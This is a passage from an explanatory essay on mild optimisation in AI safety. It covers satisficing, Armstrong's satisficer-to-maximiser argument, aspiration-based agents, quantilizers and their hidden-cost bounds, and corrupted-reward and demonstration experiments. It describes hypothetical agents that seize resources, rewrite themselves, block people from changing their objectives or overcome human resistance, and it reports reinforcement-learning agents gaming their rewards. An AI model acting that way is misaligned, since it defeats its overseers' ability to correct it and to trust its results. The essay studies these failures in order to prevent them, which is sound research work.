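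Maier and colleagues think this harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because its proxies leave many things unconstrained and the error can grow in any of them. They add that nobody can calculate in advance where optimisation will start to do harm, since that would require a mathematical description of the true goal. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, and suggest stopping training early or restricting the model's size.

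Their case for caution is stronger than their case that harm is the default. The theorems they rely on cover only particular families of probability distributions, and not knowing how often large errors occur is no evidence that they are common. The problem they describe also affects their remedy, because developers who don't know where harm begins can't tell how early to stop.

*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* is more optimistic and treats regressional and extremal failures as mistakes that people should be able to avoid. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe one way to do so without knowing the danger point in advance. In their model, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and gives the robot a new proxy based on the attributes that matter most then. Each step is a real improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person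 to keep up. For the town, this would mean switching the objective from crops to households once the households began to run short. The method fails if the robot prevents people from changing its objective, as Omohundro and Bostrom expected a maximiser to do.

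## Satisficing and why it was judged insufficient

Satisficing means settling for an option that is good enough. Herbert Simon developed the idea in the 1950s to describe how people and firms make decisions. It is the most obvious way to weaken a machine's search, and a machine that stopped once the crops had 60 units of water would have spared the town. But when writers on AI risk considered satisficing as a safety measure half a century later, they found that it allows a machine to act mildly without ensuring that it will.

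### Simon's rule

Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, objected to how much economic theory demands of a decision-maker. To maximise expected utility, people must put a value on every outcome, rank them all consistently and know how likely each one is. He saw no evidence that anyone does this in complicated situations, and looked for a rule that a creature with limited knowledge and computing power could follow.

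His rule begins with an aspiration level, the lowest result that counts as satisfactory. The decision-maker examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches this level. Someone selling a house might regard any offer above $15,000 as satisfactory. The seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but may have to accept or refuse the lower offer before a higher one arrives. The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so the search usually ends.

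Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game can go about 10²⁴ ways. When he tried satisficing on two positions, looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences.

A threshold can even be the best possible rule. Suppose the owner must sell within three days and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the last day the owner has to accept whatever comes, which is worth $15,000 on average. So on the second day the owner should refuse anything lower than $15,000, which raises the average to $16,000. On the first day, only $18,000 is worth accepting. Simon derived the general version of this calculation, but pointed out that it requires almost complete information about future offers. An ordinary seller starts with a high price and lowers it if nobody pays.

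In a companion paper the following year, Simon called this behaviour "satisficing". It was a solution for agents with limited knowledge and computing power, and a very capable machine might not have those limits. Simon also acknowledged a gap in the theory. Buyers arrive in a definite order, but a chess player chooses which moves to examine first, and Simon had no theory to predict that choice. If two moves both lead to a forced win, the rule doesn't determine which one the player will make.

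### Painting one car pink

Yudkowsky's example of mild optimisation is an AI whose owner asks it to paint one car pink. Ideally, it paints the car and stops. Suppose it has four plans to choose from:

| Plan | Chance that at least one car ends up pink |
|---|---|
| Ask a neighbour to paint the car | 0.90 |
| Paint the car | 0.97 |
| Paint the car, inspect it and touch it up | 0.999 |
| Take over the world's car factories and paint everything they make | 0.9999 |

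In the AI debate, people used the word "satisficing" for three different decision rules, which lead to different choices here.

Some used "satisficer" to mean an agent with a limited utility function, such as 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. This agent is still a hard maximiser. It gains nothing from a second pink car as such, but its expected utility equals its chance of success, so it takes over car factories to raise that chance from 0.999 to 0.9999. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of one of Bostrom's chapters, describes the same problem for an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it always gains more from becoming more certain that there really are ten than from stopping.

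The extra certainty soon becomes tiny. If each attempt to paint a car fails independently one time in a thousand, a second car raises the chance of success by about 0.001 and a third by about 0.000001. A penalty of only 0.00001 for each car painted would therefore make the agent stop at two. But the penalty becomes part of what the agent maximises, so it must cover everything people want the agent to leave alone. If it covers using paint but not taking over factories, the agent could still take over the factories.

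Others meant an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, simply painting the car is acceptable, which is an improvement. But taking over the factories is acceptable too, because the rule sets a minimum and no maximum. MIRI gave the example of a system that must make 1,234,567 paperclips with a probability of at least 99.9%. Both numbers are finite, yet a plan that uses vast resources to count and recount the paperclips still meets the requirement.

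Bostrom acknowledged this flaw in *Superintelligence*. He observed that even if an AI needs only a 95% chance of making a million paperclips, the first plan it thinks of might be to maximise the probability of success. Once it confirmed that this plan met the threshold, it would have no reason to look for a less extreme one.

Bostrom's AI follows Simon's original rule of taking the first adequate plan. With the four plans above and a threshold of 0.95, an agent that works down the table rejects the plan involving the neighbour and paints the car, while one that works up from the bottom takes over the factories. This makes the gap in Simon's theory a serious safety problem. People tend to think of ordinary plans first, but a machine considers plans in whatever order its design or training produces. If designers could ensure that harmless plans always came first, the rule would work well, but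 most of the safety would come from the ordering.

### Armstrong's argument

Even a satisficer that started out mild might not stay that way. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considered an agent that values each paperclip equally and has a target of 9, so that it is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten. He argued that, if E stands for the expected value and U for the agent's utility function,

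E(U, if some agent A maximises U) ≥ E(U, if A satisfices U)

An agent generally has higher expected utility as a maximiser than as a satisficer, because a maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. The main exception is a world in which other agents punish maximisers.

Suppose the satisficer has found a complicated strategy that reaches its target. If it can easily rewrite its own code, it can instead turn itself into a maximiser, which also reaches the target and may take less work. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers have found a very good way to stop them from rewriting themselves this way.

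The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to a satisficer, but not that the satisficer prefers it. Several commenters noticed this and asked why an agent that already expected to reach its target would change. One of them, BruceyB, replied with a case in which the agent has to change. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she gets 10 if she refuses them.

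Sally knows that if she wins, she will accept the 9 paperclips, because they meet her target. Her expected result is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. If she turns herself into a maximiser before the toss, she will refuse the first prize, and her expected result is ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Rewriting herself is the only way to reach her target.

Another commenter pointed out that Sally could choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it, without rewriting anything. Armstrong accepted this, but took it to imply that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. The example supports a weaker conclusion, because Sally could also solve her problem by raising her target to 10. She would then refuse the first prize and still be a satisficer. If her original target had been 8.5, she would not have had the problem at all.

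Other commenters proposed different definitions. One suggested that paperclips beyond the ninth should have no value. This agent would refuse a one-in-a-million chance of 100 million paperclips, which Armstrong's satisficer would accept because the expected number is 100. But it is the same as the agent with a limited utility function, so it would keep checking its nine paperclips. Another idea was to forbid the agent from ever letting its expected utility fall below the target. Armstrong answered that the agent could then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, because without new information its expectation could never fall.

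### Reflective stability

An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of its own decision-making method and so would be willing to build another agent that uses it. It is reflectively stable if it would not choose to replace that method with another. A satisficer is usually reflectively consistent, because a second satisficer can often reach the target, but it is not reflectively stable, because a maximiser can reach the target too.

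Even without rewriting itself, a satisficer might build a separate machine to gather resources, and that machine might keep gathering them after the satisficer had reached its target. Planning also involves many smaller choices, such as which supplier or route to use, and for each one, picking the highest-ranked option may be as easy as picking any adequate one. An agent could therefore end up optimising hard without deciding to become a maximiser. Quantilizers, a later proposal, were partly an attempt to avoid this.

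In 2015 Armstrong himself said that the real problem was instead that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. He imagined an agent that needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent could just press the button, but it could also turn itself into a maximiser of almost any other function, or turn the universe into cream cheese, provided that the button still got pressed. The definition of a satisficer doesn't specify what "minimum" means, even though people imagine a satisficer doing the minimum required. This criticism is more modest than the claim that satisficers want to become maximisers, but it is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on self-modification and applies even when the agent has already found a harmless plan.

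An upper limit removes the particular incentive in the 2011 argument. A commenter on Armstrong's essay described an agent that is satisfied only if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, which gives it a reason not to become a paperclip maximiser, since a maximiser would make far too many. In 2017 Armstrong described a general class of such agents, which maximise f(E(U)), where the function f rises over part of its range and falls over another, so a higher expected utility is sometimes worse.

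An upper limit on an agent's expected success does not stop it from choosing an extreme plan. Suppose the AI painting the car pink wants its chance of success to be between 0.95 and 0.98. Painting the car gives it 0.97. But it could also use a random number generator to take over the factories with probability 0.97 and do nothing otherwise. If taking them over would give it a 0.9999 chance of success, its overall chance is 0.97 × 0.9999, or about 0.97, which is also within the range.

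### Aspiration-based agents

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and a group of volunteers returned to Simon's idea in 2023. Their agents receive a range of acceptable results, called an aspiration, instead of a utility function to maximise. The group's main formal paper, *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024), shows how such an agent can plan over many steps. At each step, the agent works out an aspiration for the next step so that the whole sequence stays within the original range.

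The group illustrates a simple version of the method with a shopper who wants apples. The shopper can walk to the market, which always gets them there before closing time, or take the bus, which arrives in time with probability ⅔. The market sells apples in packs of three, and the shopper can buy one pack or two. The aspiration is to bring home between 3 and 4 apples on average.

1. The agent works out which averages are possible. Walking can lead to anything from 3 to 6 apples. Taking the bus can lead to anything from 2 to 4, because a third of the time there will be none.
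2. It chooses an action. The range from 3 to 4 fits inside the bus's range, so the agent may take the bus.
3. If the bus arrives in time, the agent adjusts its aspiration. The middle of its range, 3.5, is three-quarters of the way from 2 to 4. The point three-quarters of the way from 3 to 6, the range now possible, is 5.25. The agent keeps the width of its aspiration at 1, so it now aims for an average between 4.75 and 5.75.
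4. It can buy only 3 or 6 apples, so it chooses at random. Buying 6 with any probability from about 58% to 92% gives an average in the right range.

If the bus is late, the new aspiration is zero. The average over both cases is between about 3.2 and 3.8 apples, which meets the original aspiration. When a range is too wide to fit what is possible at the next step, the agent shrinks it, so even an agent that starts with no effective upper limit may acquire one later. Dima and colleagues point out that the agent then avoids maximisation in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

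The method also works with several measures at once. For example, the agent might have to buy exactly ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. Simon had already allowed for separate thresholds when people compare things with no common measure, such as a job's salary and climate. A commenter on Armstrong's essay thought that many targets would be safer than one, because a machine with hundreds of targets to meet would be less likely to neglect something people cared about.

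Armstrong replied that a designer could always combine the targets into one by looking only at the smallest margin. But this is stricter than requiring a plan to meet each target on average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a plan beats its first target by 3 and misses its second by 1, or the reverse. The plan beats each target by 1 on average, but its smallest margin is always −1. Dima and colleagues keep the measures separate. They calculate the results of a few reference policies, one more than the number of measures, and mix those results to find aspirations the agent can achieve. With a single measure, the reference policies are the ones that maximise and minimise it, so the agent has to calculate both extreme policies even though it aims at neither.

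They prove that the agent will meet any achievable aspiration if its model of the world is correct. The proof covers worlds with finitely many states, in which the agent can never return to a state it has left. Preparing for a task takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions between states, without searching through every policy. They could not prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, but they tested this on randomly generated, tree-shaped worlds, where the number of attempts seemed to grow in proportion to the number of measures. These experiments measured how much computation the method needed, not whether the agents behaved safely.

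The guarantee applies only to the average outcome, so it still allows extreme plans. Heitzig's group gives the example of a machine that must restore the Earth's temperature to its pre-industrial average. The machine could meet this aspiration by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

Usually only a few policies maximise a function, but many meet an aspiration, so the group's answer is to have the agent choose among them by other criteria. Dima and colleagues suggest several, such as keeping results predictable, staying close to what a person would do, and avoiding states from which the agent could throw the world into disorder if it malfunctioned. They recommend that the agent favour safer actions but keep some randomness, rather than strictly minimise any of these risks, because a flawed measure of safety can fail under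 strong optimisation like any other proxy.

Choosing good criteria is difficult even in a toy problem. The group considered an agent that must collect 14 apples in a week and can pick or eat at most six a day. Under one criterion, the agent kept its aspiration near the middle of what was still possible, and it picked six apples on each of the first two days. Under another, it tried to keep each day's change small, so it did nothing for four days, picked two apples on the fifth, and then had to pick six on each of the last two. Both criteria were meant to prevent extreme actions, but they failed because the agent used them to look only one step ahead.

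Reflective stability also remains an open problem. An aspiration with an upper limit gives the agent a reason not to maximise that quantity itself, but the agent might still meet the aspiration by building or hiring something that maximises a different one. The group says a rule against causing others to maximise is beyond the project's present scope. The group also assumes that programmers write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from whatever the system learns, which excludes designs in which a single trained network does everything.

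Another objection is that maximisation may not be the main problem. One commenter on the project imagined a machine whose goal is only a few trillion paperclips. If people would shut it down on learning of this goal, its surest way to succeed might be to take away their power to interfere. This reasoning applies most strongly to a maximiser, because a satisficer doesn't need the surest way. But suppose people would stop the machine nine times out of ten if they could. Any plan that leaves them free to act then has at most a 10% chance of success. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 must reject all such plans, which leaves only plans that overcome people's resistance.

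Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a severe problem and described aspirations as only a possible part of a safety plan. He thought a machine should refuse a task like this because carrying it out would probably interfere with other people's goals, and that the most powerful systems might need a human jury to approve their plans.

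## Quantilizers

A satisficer's threshold rules out inadequate plans, but it doesn't determine which adequate plan the satisficer will carry out. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, which draws its action at random from a distribution that its designers already trust, but only from the part with the highest expected utility. MIRI's announcement *New paper*, which appeared before Taylor presented the proposal at a workshop in 2016, describes a quantilizer based on human actions as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The utility function should lead it to better actions than a person would usually take, and the distribution of human actions should keep strange actions rare.

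The rule needs a utility function, a base distribution γ and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It works as follows:

1. List the available actions with their probabilities under γ.
2. Rank them by expected utility.
3. Starting from the top, collect actions until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last action would take the total above q, keep only as much of its probability as fits.
4. Discard everything else, divide the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1, and draw one action.

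Suppose the AI that has to paint one car pink follows this rule. The third column of the table gives the probability that a person with the same task would choose each plan, and the last two give the probabilities for quantilizers.

| Plan | Chance of a pink car | Base distribution | q = 0.5 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the world's car factories | 0.9999 | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.0001 |
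| Paint the car, inspect it and touch it up | 0.999 | 0.099999 | 0.199998 | 0.9999 |
| Paint the car | 0.97 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ask a neighbour to paint the car | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

With q at 0.01, the AI succeeds 99.9% of the time, compared with about 95% for the person. It nearly always paints the car carefully, but it takes over the factories once in ten thousand times. If q were 1, it would imitate the person. As q approaches zero, a quantilizer turns into a maximiser over the actions in the base distribution. In this example, that happens when q falls to one in a million.

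### The bound on hidden costs

Taylor assumed that the utility function leaves something out. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning any harm that the utility function ignores. It can be zero but not negative. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Σₐ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σₐ γ(a) × c(a)

The first line holds because the quantilizer keeps at most all of an action's base probability, then divides what it keeps by q. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over all actions gives the second line. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution for a 0.1-quantilizer, and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

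If one base action in a million is catastrophic and q is 0.01, the risk of catastrophe is at most one in ten thousand. The AI in the table reaches this limit because its catastrophic plan is the one most likely to produce a pink car.

Designers can use the bound without knowing which actions are catastrophic. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random will very probably get a good apple, even if they can't recognise rot, but someone searching for the most extreme apple may end up choosing only among bad ones.

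### Why a quantilizer samples from the top

Taylor also proved that no other rule gives a better guarantee under a pessimistic assumption. The assumption is that the designers know only that the average hidden cost under the base distribution is at most k, and that an adversary who has seen the agent's rule assigns costs to actions in the worst way this limit allows.

The adversary does best by putting all the cost on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. If that action has base probability γ(a), its cost can be as high as k/γ(a), so the agent's expected hidden cost is k times the factor. The agent can reduce this only by keeping the factor low. If it allows a factor of at most 1/q, it gets the most utility by raising the best actions by the full factor until it has no probability left for the rest. A quantilizer does this, and its guaranteed result is its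 average utility minus k/q.

An agent that always takes the same action does much worse against this adversary. If the action has a base probability of one in a million, the expected hidden cost can reach a million times k. Ryan Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) points out that common ways of combining imitation with optimisation have the same problem. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of its reward and its similarity to human demonstrations still chooses a single action, and if the range of actions is continuous, its possible loss has no limit.

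The choice of q depends on k. Suppose the utilities of base actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and k is 0.005.

| q | Average utility | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.900 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| 0.005 | 0.9975 | 1.000 | −0.0025 |

The best value of q here is 0.1. Below that, the utility designers can measure keeps improving while the guarantee gets worse. Demski and Garrabrant criticised quantilizers for this in *Embedded Agency*, because designers could keep making the agent more selective and see only improvements until it suddenly failed. They also asked how anyone would estimate the average error. If k were really 0.05, the guarantee at q = 0.1 would be 0.45, and the best q would be about 0.32.

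Discarding the very top of the ranking too doesn't help against Taylor's adversary, which can move the harm to whichever actions remain. The agent gives up utility, and its worst-case harm stays the same. Discarding the top makes more sense if designers have evidence that errors grow with the score, as they do in extremal Goodhart failures.

### Building a maximiser

A quantilizer's rule can make building a maximiser less likely than other adequate plans, which a satisficer's rule does not do. If a person would build a maximiser one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer based on that person's behaviour would do so at most one time in ten thousand, however well the maximiser would serve its goal. As MIRI explained, maximising can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. The same limit applies to seizing resources, provided that the base distribution makes it rare.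 The uniform distribution in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about quantilizers does not necessarily make it rare.

The protection disappears when people would build maximisers themselves often enough. Suppose the task is to design a better AI system, and 1% of the designs that engineers would propose are maximisers. If those designs have the highest expected utility, a 0.01-quantilizer always chooses one of them.

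A quantilizer is not reflectively stable either. Demski and Garrabrant note that it has no special reason to preserve its own decision rule when it improves itself or builds new agents. It ranks possible successors by expected utility, like any other action, so a maximiser may well rank highest, and only the base distribution makes the quantilizer unlikely to choose it.

### Finding a suitable base distribution

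The base distribution has to be safe, but it also has to produce solutions often enough for the quantilizer to find one. Let s be the base probability of a solution and r the base probability of a catastrophe. To find a solution reliably, the quantilizer needs a q of about s or less, so the bound on its risk is about r/s.

If r is one in a million and people would solve the problem once in a thousand attempts, the risk is at most about one in a thousand. If they would solve it once in a billion attempts, the bound r/s is 1,000, which guarantees nothing. A quantilizer can therefore make success much more reliable on tasks that people sometimes manage, but it gives no guarantee on tasks where disaster is more likely than success.

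MIRI gave the example of an AI that has to cure cancer. It might reduce cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. A quantilizer based on human actions would rarely do this, because a person would hardly ever do it. But a person would also hardly ever find a cure for cancer, so the designers might need to set q too low to keep that protection.

A low q also takes more computation. The simplest way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw many actions from the base distribution, estimate the expected utility of each and choose among the best. On average it takes 1/q draws to find one action in the top q, which means a million draws if q is one in a million.

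Demski and Garrabrant asked where trusted distributions would come from. Designers could train a model to imitate people, but the bound would then apply to the model's distribution, including its mistakes. Suppose no person would take a certain disastrous action, but the model gives it a probability of one in ten thousand. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer could take it one time in a hundred.

### Hidden benefits

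Taylor's guarantee assumes that the utility function may overlook harm but not benefits. To drop this assumption, Carey split true performance into an explicit reward that is available to the agent and an implicit reward that isn't. The implicit reward can be positive or negative. Carey assumed only that the demonstrations are adequate, meaning their average implicit reward is at least −k. The best possible guarantee then depends on what else the designers know.

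| Limit on the implicit reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | A quantilizer | Its average explicit reward − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c | Maximising or imitation | The larger of (highest explicit reward − c) and (average explicit reward of the demonstrations − k) |
| No limit | Imitation | Average explicit reward of the demonstrations − k |

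For example, a hospital might rank shifts by how many patients the nurse saw. Suppose nurses wash their hands properly on 90% of shifts, each with an implicit reward of 10, and skip it on the other 10%, each with an implicit reward of −90. The average is zero, so k is zero and the demonstrations look safe. But skipping hand-washing saves time, so those shifts rank highest. A 0.1-quantilizer copies only those shifts and gets −90, which is exactly the loss the first row of the table allows when c is 10.

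If implicit rewards have no upper limit, an adversary can make the loss arbitrarily large for every q below 1. Any quantilizer that differs from the demonstrations makes some actions rarer, and those could be the actions with enormous hidden benefits. If implicit rewards have a lower limit instead, the designers know the worst that can happen. If the best action has an explicit reward of 100 and its implicit reward can subtract at most 10, a maximiser gets at least 90, and sampling among lower-scoring actions does not raise that minimum.

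Taylor had raised a similar problem about ordinary actions. Leaving for work a minute late might, through a long chain of events, have very good or very bad effects. These effects roughly cancel out over many ordinary actions. But a very capable machine might predict some of them, and the actions it selects could keep the harms without the benefits that used to offset them. If hidden costs count only the harm, their average under the base distribution is already large, and multiplying it by 1/q gives a useless bound on the quantilizer's expected cost.

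The guarantee is most plausible for a narrow task in which people's usual behaviour has little value that the utility function misses. It is much harder to defend for a machine with a wide range of tasks, whose actions could have large effects of both kinds.

### Repeated choices

The bound covers a single decision. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of ten steps with q = 0.1, it can make each step up to 10 times more likely than under the base distribution. A sequence of ten steps can therefore become up to ten billion (10¹⁰) times more likely. If a disastrous sequence has a base probability of one in a trillion, its probability can rise to one in a hundred.

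Treating the whole sequence as one action avoids this. With q at 0.1, no sequence becomes more than 10 times more likely, so the probability of the disastrous one is at most one in a hundred billion. But the agent gains less utility. Suppose the utilities of the steps are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Quantilizing every step separately adds an average of about 17.5 to the total, whereas quantilizing the whole sequence adds about 5.5.

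Separate quantilizing is safer if the harms from different steps add up. If each of the ten steps has a one-in-a-million chance of causing its own unrelated accident under the base distribution, the expected number of accidents is ten in a million. Separate quantilizing raises this to at most a hundred in a million, because the factor of 10 applies to each step's expected harm and does not compound across steps.

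Taylor warned against relying on this. In one example, an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution gives each choice a probability of one half. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the result as a program. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution. Yet the series of trades could encode a dangerous AI, which random trading would practically never do. Taylor did not expect independent quantilizing to produce this result, but used the example to show that choices that are harmless separately may be harmful in combination.

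In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizers to the step-by-step choices of Markov decision processes. The hidden cost becomes an unknown penalty in the reward function, so it adds up over the steps. Kosoy proved that the best policy can choose each action from the current state alone, and that a computer can find such a policy in polynomial time. So planning as a quantilizer is not fundamentally harder than planning as an ordinary maximiser. The assumption about penalties still matters, because the model would account for the trading disaster only if its description of the current state included the file of recorded trades.

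### An optimiser with a short output

A contributor to LessWrong argued in 2021 that a quantilizer is just an optimiser with a very short output. By this argument, a q-quantilizer achieves about as much as a perfect optimiser whose plan must fit into log₂(1/q) bits, which is fewer than 7 bits when q is 0.01 and about 20 when q is one in a million. Researchers at MIRI had already considered making an AI safe by restricting its outputs and had not been satisfied, so the contributor judged quantilizers a failure too.

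Only about 2ⁿ plans fit into n bits, so the best one makes up roughly one part in 2ⁿ of the total. A quantilizer that samples from those plans with q slightly below that fraction must choose the best plan or one just as good. Conversely, an optimiser can use a fixed procedure to generate a long list of random plans, and about one in every 1/q of them is in the top q. The optimiser can specify the first such plan by its position in the list, which takes about log₂(1/q) bits plus a constant number for the instructions.

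The comparison shows that limiting selection to a small amount does not guarantee safety. A single bit can cause a disaster if it determines whether a missile is launched. If the base distribution consists of random computer code, about one sample in a million will begin with a given dangerous program 20 bits long, and a quantilizer with a q of one in a million could always choose such a sample.

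But the argument compares how well the two agents pursue a goal, whereas Taylor's guarantee concerns the harm they might do. It also assumes that plans can be arbitrary programs, with shorter ones more likely. Suppose instead that the optimiser uses its 7 bits to choose one of 128 freshly sampled plans that a person might have made. It then can't write a program of its own, and no plan becomes more than 128 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Developers now do something similar when they pick the best of several answers from a language model. Choosing among such samples differs from writing seven bits of unrestricted instructions mainly because of the base distribution.

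The constant also matters, because if the two agents match only to within 10 bits, the corresponding values of 1/q can differ by a factor of about 1,000. That difference could turn a risk of one in ten thousand into one in ten, though it may be unimportant in a mathematical theory of computation.

### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applied quantilization to agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

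Without any assumptions about which rewards are wrong, no agent can do well. For all the robot knows, the shower's reward is real and the reward for baking cakes is false. Everitt and colleagues therefore assumed that few states are corrupt, that many offer a high true reward, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. A reward maximiser can still miss almost all of the available true reward by settling in a corrupt state. An agent that treats rewards only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly, because it cannot tell from its observations which states are corrupt.

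Their quantilising agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, chooses one of them at random and stays there. If one of 1,000 states is corrupt, setting δ to about 0.968 gives the best guarantee. The assumptions then ensure that at least 32 states qualify, so the agent has at most about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one. Its average true reward is at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94, which is at most about 0.06 less than that of an agent that knows the true rewards.

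This differs from Taylor's rule because the agent uses a reward threshold instead of a fraction q and gives every qualifying state the same probability. The method needs no human demonstrations, but good states must greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues explain that randomness helps because a maximiser seeks out the states where errors have inflated the reward, and that it would not help if corruption affected states at random.

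Other kinds of randomness offer less protection. Suppose 99 of 100 actions lead to a corrupt state that seems worth 1, and the other leads to an uncorrupted state worth nearly 1. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and occasionally takes a random one will spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state. The quantilising agent samples states instead of actions, so it has an even chance of reaching the uncorrupted one.

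They tested the agent on a grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal squares, each with a true reward of 0.9, and the empty squares had 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method, and its softmax version chooses actions more randomly, favouring those with higher estimated values.

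| Agent | 1 goal square | 2 goal squares | 4 goal squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning observed a reward of about 0.92 in every version because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square. With four goal squares, the quantilising agents observed about the same reward, but most of it was real. Their results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.32 to 0.39.

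An even choice among the goal squares and the corrupt one would give an average of 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The agents came close to these averages with two or four goals but fell short with one, badly so at the higher thresholds. The experiment supports the theory for cases where good squares outnumber bad ones, but a grid this small is weak evidence of whether the method would work in a large environment.

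In most environments an agent can't collect a high reward by staying in one place, so Everitt and colleagues also defined a general version that samples whole policies. It chooses among high-scoring policies that get their rewards from different states, since many high-scoring policies might get their reward from the same corrupt state. Finding these policies means evaluating every fixed policy, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledged was impractical.

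In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, circling for points scored only about 20% more than winning the race. They also speculated that by giving up about that much of its score, a quantilising agent could choose from a wide range of winning strategies.

### Tests with human demonstrations

Carey's experiments came closer to Taylor's proposal because they used human play as the base distribution. Carey changed the rewards in three simulated tasks so that the agent's explicit reward differed from its true performance.

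- Mountain Car: the agent drives a car out of a valley, and its true score falls by 1 at every step until it reaches the finish. The explicit reward is how far to the right the car is. The experimenter supplied 901 demonstrations.
- Hopper: a one-legged robot should move forward without falling over. The explicit reward is how far it leans forward at the ankle. Carey and a student volunteer produced 3,835 demonstrations in about four hours.
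- Video Pinball: the explicit reward is the game's own score, but the true score includes a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely and earn points. Carey took 380 demonstrations from a public collection of human games.

For each task, Carey trained one neural network to imitate all the demonstrations, and trained the quantilizers to imitate only the top fraction q, ranked by explicit reward. The results cover values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01, with five training runs each, although the method description gives 0.125 as the lowest value. A third kind of agent used reinforcement learning to maximise the explicit reward.

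The reinforcement learning agents exploited the explicit reward in every task. One parked its car on the right-hand hill, away from the finish, another made its robot lean forward until it fell over, and the third trapped the pinball. The quantilizers had higher true scores than these agents in all three tasks.

The quantilizers compared less favourably with plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with a q of 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but those with a larger q did little better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization outperforms the baselines, but the reinforcement learning agents were the only baselines it outperformed on all three tasks.

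The results also don't follow the theory closely. Only Video Pinball satisfies the condition for Taylor's guarantee, because its implicit reward can never be positive, yet the quantilizers did best in Hopper. In that game, a forward lean correlates with better performance among human players, so selecting demonstrations by lean also selects better ones.

Carey suggests that practice might fall short of theory because the quantilizers had only a sample of demonstrations and because the networks only approximated the distribution they were meant to learn. The sample shrinks quickly as q falls. With q at 0.01, a quantilizer would have about 38 demonstrations to learn from in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. With so few, having more demonstrations may help more than selecting better ones.

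LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a discussion of risk-averse AI published by the research organisation Forethought, one participant called training a quantilizer an open problem.

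## MIRI's mild optimization agenda

Quantilizers were one answer to the broader question of how to build a machine that pursues a goal without trying too hard. In 2016 MIRI made that question part of its research agenda under the name "mild optimization". By then its researchers were also planning for an AI that would carry out a limited task and stop. This was a change from Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and would then act on the answer.

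### From humanity's values to limited tasks

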